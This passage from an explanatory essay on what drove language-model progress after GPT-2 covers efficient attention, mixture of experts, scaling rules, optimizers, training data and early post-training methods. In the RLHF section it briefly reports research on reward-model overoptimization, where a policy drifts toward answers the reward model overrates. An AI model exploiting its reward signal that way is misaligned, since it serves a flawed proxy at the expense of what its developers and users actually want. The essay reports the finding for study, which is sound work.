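### Reading less of the text

A layer can also save work by looking at fewer of the earlier tokens. With sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent ones, and the software can discard keys and values as they drop out of the window. Google's Gemma 2 used a window of 4,096 tokens in every other layer. Gemma 3 has five windowed layers for every layer that sees the whole text, and the window is only 1,024 tokens. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the average layer then stores:

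(5 × 1,024 + 131,072) ÷ 6 ≈ 22,700 tokens

Gemma 3 needs 17% of the full cache, compared with 52% for Gemma 2's arrangement, because five of every six layers see only a window of recent text. Information from further back can reach the newest token only through the sixth layer, which sees everything. In Google's tests, the windows barely affected quality, but they may not make the model faster. Raschka notes that Mistral dropped the technique in Mistral Small 3.1, a model built for quick responses, and he suspects that the heavily optimized code for ordinary grouped-query attention saves more time than a window would.

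A window keeps tokens because they are recent, whereas a question at the end of a long document may depend on one sentence near the beginning. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which it used in V3.2, chooses tokens by relevance. A small extra component called an indexer gives every earlier entry a rough score:

score = Σ wₕ × max(0, qₕ · K)

Here K is a short key for the earlier entry, qₕ is one of several short queries made from the newest token, and wₕ is that query's weight. Full attention then runs on only the k entries with the highest scores. The indexer still scores every earlier entry, so computation still grows with the length of the text, but each entry takes much less of it. The cache stays as large as before, because any entry might be among the top k for some later token.

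*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek shrank the cache as well. Some layers merge the keys and values of each block of m tokens into one entry, using a weighted average with learned weights, and then apply the indexer to the merged entries. Other layers merge much larger blocks and attend to all the merged entries. In both, each merged entry serves as both key and value, and all the heads share it. A token can't see the unfinished block it belongs to, so every layer also keeps a window of recent tokens unmerged.

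With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache, although it uses more parameters per token. If V3.2 stores the same 70 KB per token as V3, its cache at that length is about 74 GB and V4-Pro's is about 7 GB, compared with 322 GB for GPT-2's layers. Part of the reduction in cache comes from storing most of the cached numbers in one byte instead of two, rather than from changes to the layers.

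### Mixture of experts

The other large saving is in the feed-forward layer, which held two-thirds of each GPT-2 block's parameters. A mixture of experts replaces that layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Each expert has its own parameters and learns its role during training, so it need not specialize in a subject such as chemistry or French.

Most blocks of DeepSeek V3 have 256 such experts and a router that chooses among them. The router has a learned vector for each expert. It multiplies the token's vector by each of these, converts the results to scores between 0 and 1, and selects the eight experts with the highest scores to run. The network adds their outputs, weighting each by its expert's share of the eight scores' total. If only two experts ran, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their outputs would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

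A router with no balancing mechanism tends to overuse the experts it happens to favour early on. They get more training, become more useful and are chosen even more often, while the rest learn little. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because the experts sit on different chips, and when one chip has too many tokens to process, the others wait for it. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty interferes with training the model to predict text.

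DeepSeek mostly avoids the penalty by giving each expert an adjustable bonus, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, the training software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones by a fixed amount. The bonus affects only which experts run, and the weights on their outputs still come from the original scores. DeepSeek kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

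A ninth expert, the shared expert, runs for every token. Raschka says it probably helps because the other experts don't each have to learn the patterns that every token needs. Developers disagree about whether it matters. Alibaba left it out of Qwen3, and Junyang Lin, one of the model's developers, told Raschka that the team had not found a significant enough improvement and was worried about serving costs. Qwen3-Next, released later in 2025, has a shared expert again.

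Each expert in V3 has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. The sums for the 58 blocks that use experts are:

All 257 experts: 257 × 44 million × 58 ≈ 656 billion parameters

The nine that run: 9 × 44 million × 58 ≈ 23 billion parameters

Attention, the first three blocks and the embeddings account for the rest of the model's 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this training. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as much, because it runs every parameter for every token. DeepSeek puts the pretraining at 2.66 million GPU hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour, excluding its earlier research and test runs.

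### Sparse and dense models at equal cost

That factor of 18 overstates the advantage of sparse models, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would presumably perform better than V3. The layers in V3 come from an earlier design called DeepSeekMoE. A DeepSeekMoE model with 16 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active, matched the performance of a dense model with 7 billion when both trained on the same amount of text. It needed much less computation but more than twice the memory.

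In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a sparse model still outperforms a dense one when both have the same total parameters, training computation and data. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. They tuned the proportions of the sparse models first, and tuned the dense ones too, so that a poor setup would not put either at a disadvantage.

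A sparse model that runs a fifth of its parameters does roughly a fifth of the work per token, so the same computing budget covers up to five times as many tokens. Li and colleagues removed this data advantage by training the sparse model on the same text more than once. The sparse models still beat the dense ones at predicting held-out text and on later tasks. Running about 20% of the parameters gave the best results at both model sizes and with different amounts of data.

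This is good evidence that sparse layers do more than trade computation for memory, at least in small models. It doesn't explain why laboratories build models as sparse as they do. DeepSeek V3 runs 5.5% of its parameters and Kimi K3 runs 3.7%, far below the 20% that worked best for Li and colleagues. The likely reason is that Li and colleagues held total size fixed, because memory is a real constraint when serving a model, while a laboratory with memory to spare can keep adding experts that need little extra computation. The 20% figure is also disputed. Another 2025 study, by Abnar and colleagues, found that the best degree of sparsity changes with model size, though Li and colleagues suspect that its models had too little training to show this reliably.

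### What the open-weight reports of 2026 disclose

By 2026 large open models had converged on a common design. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as many small experts, a router that picks the top few for each token, some way of balancing the load and, optionally, a shared expert. The survey groups DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 under this design, though they differ in detail.

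| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.56 billion | 1.56 billion | 100% | Ordinary |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | Latent |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | Latent |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | Latent |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | Grouped-query in some layers |
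| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Compressed, partly sparse |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | Latent in 24 of 93 layers |

*Kimi K2* (2025) introduces a trillion-parameter model that Raschka found to be basically DeepSeek V3 with more experts and fewer attention heads. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government programme that also follows V3's pattern, with latent attention and shared experts. Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Raschka lists at 125 billion parameters with 6 billion active, has about the same degree of sparsity.

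Moonshot and Nvidia both changed the experts themselves. Nemotron 3 Ultra shrinks each token's vector from 8,192 numbers to 2,048 before sending it to the experts and expands the result afterwards. Each expert then needs much less computation, so Nvidia can run 22 of 512 for every token. Kimi K3 does the same, shrinking vectors from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and adds two shared experts to the 16 its router picks.

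Nvidia reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra produces text 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6, at about the same accuracy. It is only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which also replaces some of its attention layers with a mechanism that needs less computation. Nvidia ran its own model on its own serving software and the other models on a different program, so some of the advantage may come from the software.

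DeepSeek V4 also has a change that, like the attention residuals in Kimi K3, is meant to make the model better rather than cheaper. GPT-2 has one running vector, while V4 keeps several side by side and mixes them at every layer. Earlier versions of this idea made training unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek fixed this by requiring the numbers in the mixing matrix to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to one, so that repeated mixing can't make the vectors grow without limit.

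### Cheaper computation and new abilities

The obvious objection is that making layers cheaper to run doesn't make a model smarter. Most of these methods count as successful if quality doesn't noticeably change. Raschka calls grouped-query attention mainly a workaround for efficiency, and Google justifies its narrow windows on the grounds that quality hardly changed. A good example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Kimi, the Moonshot brand that sells it, describes in its announcement as K3 with much more post-training. It scores 61.2% on the company's own benchmark of long coding tasks, up from K3's 55.95%, and the change to 24 attention layers is unlikely to account for much of that gain. On this view, the network determines what a model costs to run, but its abilities come from training.

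The reply is right about many single changes, but it leaves out two abilities that came fairly directly from layers that need less computation, which are reading long texts and storing more knowledge. RoPE removed GPT-2's hard limit of 1,024 tokens, but ordinary attention would still have needed far too much computation to make a million tokens practical for everyday use. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, reasons about as well as the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro when it is allowed to think for longer, but it does worse on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller size. A parameter that is rarely used can still store something useful, and mixture of experts can add such parameters with little extra computation.

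More importantly, the training that gets the credit itself takes computation. By the formula C = 6ND, pretraining V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than DeepSeek V3 needed for 14.8 trillion. Yet the V4-Flash base model beats that of V3.2, the later version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. Better data and a new optimizer must explain part of the improvement, and DeepSeek doesn't separate their effects from those of the layers. Still, with V3's 37 billion active parameters instead of 13 billion, training on the same 32 trillion tokens would have taken nearly three times as much computation.

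Reinforcement learning depends even more on efficient inference. The model has to generate every attempt at a problem token by token, with a growing cache, so the compute needed to serve a model becomes part of the compute needed to train it. With ordinary attention, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as many steps as one of 1,000 tokens but about 10,000 times as much attention work, because each step also attends to a longer text. *DeepSeek-V4* describes this growth as a basic limit on long reasoning. Kimi likewise lists long-context inference and training efficiency among what Moonshot had to optimize so that extra reinforcement learning would keep bringing gains.

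Much of the recent training therefore depends on the more efficient layers, but their contribution is easy to overstate. If the DeepSeekMoE result held at V3's scale, a dense model would need about 100 billion parameters to match V3 and would use nearly three times as much computation. The difference would be eighteenfold only if the dense model needed all 671 billion parameters. The savings in attention grow with length, from small for a short question and answer to very large for an agent that works through hundreds of thousands of tokens.

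## The view that scaling rules, optimizers and data made the difference in pretraining

Cheaper layers let a developer buy more training for the same money, but the result also depends on how the developer divides the computation between model size and training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by comparing two models with the same architecture and about the same training computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%.

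The network's architecture would not explain that gap. People who credit pretraining with most of the progress since GPT-2 point to changes like this one in how developers divide their computation, and to better optimizers and text. They make their boldest claims about text, where the evidence is hardest to interpret.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

By the formula C = 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of computation can double the number of parameters, N, only by halving the number of training tokens, D. Kaplan and colleagues offered the first widely used rule for this choice. They fitted the loss of a model after S training steps with a size term and a training term:

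L = (a/N)^0.076 + (b/S)^0.76

Here a and b are fitted constants. Doubling the number of steps shrinks the training term by 41%, but doubling the number of parameters shrinks the size term by only 5%. A fairly short run therefore gets most of the benefit of longer training, and after that the loss falls much further only if the model grows. From this they derived that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with 100 times the computation would train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. The large models of the next two years fit that pattern. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG all trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

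Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses, they fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving smaller models more text so that every run used the full budget. For each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text. The best size grew with the computing budget C as C^0.49, and the best number of tokens as C^0.51. The other two analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.46 and 0.54. All three imply that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate.

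One of those analyses fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The fit put α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Because these exponents are similar, the size and data terms shrink at similar rates, so it makes sense to increase both model size and data.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens and one with 10 billion on 205 billion. Practitioners shorten this to D = 20N. Putting it into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², which shows what OpenAI could have done with GPT-3's computation:

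GPT-3: C = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Best size: N = √(3.15 × 10²³ ÷ 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

Best amount of text: D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

Under the later rule, the same computation should have been used to train a model less than a third as large on more than three times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it over about 130 billion tokens for every model and used losses from partway through training. Midway through its schedule, while the adjustments are still large, a run has a higher loss than a run planned to end at that point. Small compute budgets allow only short runs, so this method overestimated the loss they could achieve.

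*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes other causes that later researchers found. The models were small, a warm-up of fixed length took up too much of the short runs, and the parameter count left out the embeddings. Leaving out the embeddings matters a lot for the smallest models. A model with two blocks and vectors of 128 numbers has 0.4 million parameters in its blocks and about 7 million in total. Counting only the blocks makes the growth from such a model to a large one look much larger than it was.

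Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the computing budgets typical of 2023, switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule cut the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 3.7. They assume that developers had been following the Kaplan rule, which nobody outside the laboratories can confirm. The factor also depends on scale, because the two rules nearly agree at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues could test and diverge at larger ones. This is probably why nobody noticed the mistake in the Kaplan rule until someone used a large budget to check it.

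The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla does not fully isolate the effect of the scaling rule, because DeepMind also gave Chinchilla a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mix of text. These changes are small compared with the fourfold difference in size, and the 400 smaller runs also support the scaling rule, but the changes probably account for some of the performance gap.

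### Why laboratories train past the ratio

Few developers now stop training at 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues sought the lowest training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, so their rule does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards.

Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, a third of the 6N that training takes. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, running it has taken as much computation as training it. The 51-billion-parameter model in the example would reach that point after 3 trillion tokens, which a popular assistant processes quickly. From then on, a smaller model that trained for longer and reached the same quality takes less computation overall. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for smaller models, because the model has to generate all its own attempts.

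| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 2.8 billion | 9 trillion | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 2.8 billion | 18 trillion | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
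| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |

The two models with about 3 billion parameters have extreme ratios because their developers meant them to need little compute to run. For a mixture of experts, the ratio depends on whether one counts active or total parameters. DeepSeek V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla figure. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to dense models, where the two counts are the same, so the rule doesn't establish which one to use.

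### AdamW

A parameter's gradient, g, is how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter against its gradient by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. This works badly in a large network because some gradients are thousands of times larger than others, so a learning rate small enough for the parameters with large gradients barely moves the rest.

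Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models with Adam, and most laboratories later moved to its variant AdamW. For each parameter w, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how far back the averages reach, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 10 and another's is steadily 0.001, m/√v is about 1 for both, so both move by about η per step. If a gradient is noisy and keeps switching between +1 and −1, m stays near zero while v stays near 1, so the parameter hardly moves.

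The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and is the W in AdamW. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Adam with AdamW and found that the AdamW model pulled ahead only about 80% of the way through training but finished clearly better. Anyone who had stopped the comparison halfway would have picked the wrong optimizer, and stopping too early has misled people in later comparisons too.

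### What Muon does differently

AdamW treats each parameter separately, but most of a network's parameters belong to matrices, and the entries of a matrix work together. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix as a whole.

Suppose the running average of the gradients for a small weight matrix has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). This average multiplies a pair of equal inputs by 10 and a pair of opposite inputs, such as 1 and −1, by 0.1. If the gradients held steady, AdamW would turn every entry into about 1. The resulting update would respond only to the sum of the two inputs, so opposite inputs would cancel out. Muon instead keeps the directions in which the matrix acts and sets the strength of each to 1. The result has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it changes the network's response to equal inputs and to opposite inputs by the same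 amount.

In general, Muon splits the running average M into its directions and their strengths, called singular values, and discards the strengths:

M = UΣVᵀ, and the update is O = UVᵀ

Without this step, a few strong directions would dominate the learning. Computing U and V exactly is slow on the chips that train networks, so Muon divides M by its overall size and then repeats a calculation that needs only matrix multiplication:

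X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Each round turns every singular value s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and further rounds keep it between about 0.7 and 1.2. That is precise enough, since in Liu, Su and colleagues' *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), ten rounds gave more accurate results than five but no better models.

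Liu and colleagues at Moonshot found that the original version of Muon lost its advantage in longer runs. Weights grew too large over time, so they added AdamW's weight decay. They also rescaled Muon's updates, whose size depended on the matrix's shape. For a feed-forward matrix with GPT-2's dimensions, 1,600 by 6,400, the typical entry of O is 1/√6,400, or 0.0125, far smaller than AdamW's steps. Multiplying by √6,400 and then by 0.2 brings the steps to about AdamW's usual size, so Muon can reuse AdamW's learning rate. Embeddings and normalization still use AdamW.

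### How much Muon saves

Liu and colleagues trained five models, with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, using both Muon and AdamW. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss. The curves they fitted to the losses are 2.506 × C^−0.052 for Muon and 2.608 × C^−0.054 for AdamW, where C is training computation. AdamW's curve is slightly steeper, so if the fits hold, Muon's saving shrinks as computation grows.

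Liu and colleagues also trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, and an otherwise identical model that used AdamW. After 1.2 trillion tokens, Moonlight solved 37.2% of short programming problems and the AdamW model solved 29.3%, while the two scored about the same on MMLU. But they made this comparison partway through the learning-rate schedule.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that optimizer comparisons can mislead. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives, tuning each one separately, and saw rankings reverse as the learning rate fell. They also found that many claimed speedups relied on weak baselines. Adjusting only the learning rate in an AdamW recipe that many earlier papers had used made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, which matched the gain reported for several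 new optimizers over that recipe.

Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and only 1.1 times as fast for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. Liu and colleagues fitted their curves at the Chinchilla ratio itself. Laboratories train far past that ratio, so Wen and colleagues' smaller figure is probably the better guide for them, though it comes from small models.

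Nvidia's researchers found a different advantage at larger scale, where Muon could use more tokens per step than AdamW without worse results. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained mixtures of experts with up to 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Muon averaging gradients over 75 million tokens per step gave about the same benchmark results as AdamW with 25 million, and AdamW got worse with larger steps. Using more tokens per step lets more chips work at once, so Muon can shorten a run even where it saves little computation. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with twice as many tokens per step raised the average coding score from 59.0% to 63.5% but lowered the mathematics score from 84.0% to 80.8%.

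*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar advantage at large step sizes in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2. But models reach that loss early in training, and 2 billion tokens are a tiny part of a modern run.

Developers of large open models have adopted Muon anyway. PyTorch, the software most laboratories use to build networks, lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant. A 10% saving is worth having on a run that costs millions of dollars, and Muon also needs half as much memory as Adam for its running averages. But even Moonshot's own estimate, that Muon halves the compute needed for training, is smaller than the 3.7-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Chinchilla rule.

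### From Reddit links to filtered web crawls

Under the Chinchilla rule, GPT-3's compute budget called for a trillion tokens of text, about 100 times what WebText held. GPT-2's method of collecting pages linked from Reddit could not supply that much, because users had not linked to enough good pages. Developers went back to Common Crawl, which OpenAI had rejected for GPT-2, and looked for ways to clean it automatically.

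Cleaning starts with software that extracts the text of each page and discards menus, advertisements and code. Kaplan and colleagues used a program written for news articles. Extraction errors leave sentences in pieces, and a model trained on the result learns to predict broken text. Developers then deduplicate the pages, because many sites copy the same article. They remove exact copies first and then near-copies, which they find by comparing short runs of words. Repeated text wastes computation and encourages a model to memorize. They then use simple rules to discard pages that are too short, repetitive or in the wrong language.

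Most of the recent effort has gone into the last step, a classifier that scores every remaining page. Typically a strong language model grades a sample of pages, for example by how well they explain something, and a much smaller model learns to predict the grades. The smaller model is fast enough to score billions of pages, and developers keep those with the highest scores. The classifier for a newer dataset, UltraFineWeb, instead learned to predict which text would improve a model's results. Classifiers select pages for quality, as Reddit's votes did for GPT-2, but they can also score pages that no Reddit user linked to.

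Wen and colleagues used DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, about 400 times as many as WebText. They added 250 billion tokens of code and 55 billion of mathematical text. Many developers also choose the order in which a model trains on its data. The final 500 billion of Moonlight's 5.7 trillion training tokens were its best text, a selection of mathematics, code and reasoning.

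The gains from this filtering are hard to measure because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. Researchers therefore train small models on different datasets and compare their benchmark scores. DCLM's developers claim that their dataset cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues point out that in the same tests, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. They ran no data experiments themselves, and they warn that results from small models may not carry over to large ones. A large run needs so much text that its developers can't keep only the best pages.

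### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers also have models write training text. A model can rewrite a rambling web page as a textbook passage, turn a passage into questions and answers, or work through a mathematics problem step by step. In mathematics and code, a program can check the result and discard the failures. Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on text written to resemble textbooks, did well for their size.

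In distillation, one model learns from another's output. In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "The cat sat on the", it learns that "mat" is likely, "floor" is nearly as likely and "of" is unlikely, whereas ordinary text shows only the word that came next. Companies rarely give outsiders these probabilities, but anyone who pays for access can collect a model's answers and train on them. The answers carry less information per token but still pass on the teacher's way of solving a problem.

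### The argument that most algorithmic progress is data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into added computation and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever computation doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of the remainder comes from data. Millidge acknowledged a few real algorithmic gains, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mid-training and perhaps Muon, but considered most of them tiny compared with the gains from better text.

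The main evidence is a comparison between Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, and Qwen3, released by Alibaba in 2025. Millidge describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. A model trained on more of the kind of text Llama 2 used would need many times the computation to match Qwen3, if it could match it at all. Millidge also suspects that people credit scale with gains that came from data. A model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's text would do much worse than GPT-4, but no laboratory has published such a model, so nobody sees the difference.

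The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate the effect of the data. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more data as well as better data, and the released models also differ in their post-training. Millidge presented his view as an impression from experience and proposed testing it properly by training an old recipe and a new one on both old and new text with the same amount of computation. Patel and Han later ran a small version of this test and found that data had contributed more than the model recipe.

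AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel took the argument further in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions. Developers have broadened the training data with the help of experts who write examples for one skill after another, including skills as narrow as converting old documents into tidy Word files.

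Larger models would not close that gap. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, when a developer splits a compute budget optimally between model size and data, the size term of the loss is β/α, or about 0.8, times the data term. With infinitely many parameters the size term would vanish, so the data term could grow to 1.8 times its previous value without raising the loss. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the model could reach the same loss with about eight times less text (1.8^(1/0.28)). Patel estimates a factor of about ten, compared with a gap of thousands to millions between models and people. This assumes that the formula holds far outside the range it was fitted to.

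Patel's other evidence is that trailing laboratories catch up within months. They can distil data from the public interfaces of leading models, but they can't copy training settings or small architectural improvements that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if these hidden improvements drove most of the progress.

When a model trained on a stronger model's answers catches up quickly, this shows that answers are enough to pass on an ability, but not how the stronger model got it. The new model benefits from everything that made those answers good, including the stronger model's size, optimizer and reinforcement learning. Trailing laboratories can also catch up by reading the many published designs and hiring people who worked elsewhere.

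### What spending shows

If data drives progress, we would expect laboratories to spend a lot on it. Millidge noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell expert-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from the large laboratories. Patel estimates the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to pass $10 billion soon.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that laboratories spend far more on researchers and on computation for experiments than on human-made examples. Greenblatt estimates that if each company had held its spending on such examples at about $100 million a year, progress would have been less than 25% slower. In Greenblatt's view, labelling mostly takes sound general judgement, which models can increasingly supply themselves. Models have also improved quickly at mathematics and computer security,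 although Anthropic, for one, does not seem to hire many specialists to label data in those fields.

The 25% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is a stronger reply to Patel than to Millidge. Greenblatt counts designing a better web filter as research and development, while Millidge would count it as data progress. Both could be right if most of the gain from data comes from a few researchers finding better ways to select and generate text, and little comes from paying thousands of experts to write examples.

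### What benchmarks reward

A harder objection to the case for data is that benchmarks favour models trained on similar material. Millidge also made this point, comparing the models' rising scores to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores that some researchers attribute to schooling in the kinds of thinking the tests require. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, the material common benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages and would probably beat Qwen3 on a test about obscure forum posts from 2008, but the benchmarks don't cover those. Part of Qwen3's lead therefore reflects the similarity between its training data and the benchmarks.

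Measuring loss on a fixed set of text avoids this problem but can understate progress from data. If a developer replaces web pages in the training data with worked solutions, the model may solve many more problems without predicting web pages any better, so its loss would not improve. Gundlach and colleagues measure progress by loss, and they leave data out of their main total because they consider the published estimates too uncertain. Accounts based on loss will therefore tend to find much less progress from data than accounts based on benchmarks.

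Whether it matters that the training resembles the test depends on the test. Training on multiple-choice questions makes a model better at answering them, which few people need. Training on software repair makes it better at work that companies pay for, even if the model learned each kind of repair from thousands of examples where a person would have needed a few. The resemblance therefore does fairly little to weaken the claim that data made models more useful, but showing that data made them more capable in general requires tests that the developers did not have in mind when they chose the text.

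## The view that reinforcement learning after pretraining made the difference

OpenAI's o3 is far better at mathematics, science and programming than GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier, even though their base models predict text about equally well. People who credit post-training with most of the recent progress point to gaps like this one, which are hard to explain by a new architecture or better pretraining. Post-training changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025.

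### Imitation, then human preferences

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the standard recipe for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by contractors. Imitating these responses can't easily make a model better than the people who wrote them, and it gives the model no information about its own mistakes.

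Human feedback supplies some of that information, and people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. The network that learns their preferences, called the reward model, gives each answer a score r and predicts their choices from the scores:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would choose A, and if A scores three points higher, it predicts 95%.

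Reinforcement learning then updates the language model, which researchers call the policy. The quantity that this policy update tries to raise is:

r − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

Here π is the probability that the current model gives to its answer, π₀ is the probability that the imitation-trained model gives to the same answer, and β sets the size of the penalty for a difference between them. Without this penalty, the model drifts towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As they optimized harder, the reward model's score kept rising, while the score from a stand-in for human judgement rose at first and then fell. A developer therefore has to stop optimizing early.

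InstructGPT's training method improved GPT-3's answers considerably with little additional compute. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. But the contractors were judging whether the answers followed instructions, and a model can improve a great deal at that without learning to solve harder problems.

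### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. The Allen Institute for AI named the method in 2024, in its work on the Tülu 3 models. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely available model to show the capabilities this kind of training could produce.

These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so writing intermediate steps lets it do more calculation on a hard problem than answering immediately would, and later tokens can attend to the earlier results. The checker tests only the final answer, so nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like. If checking a sum or abandoning a bad approach leads to more right answers, training makes the model do it more often.

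### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek's method for this training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model first writes a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each answer a reward r, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each answer then gets a weight, called its advantage, which compares it with the rest of the group:

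A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

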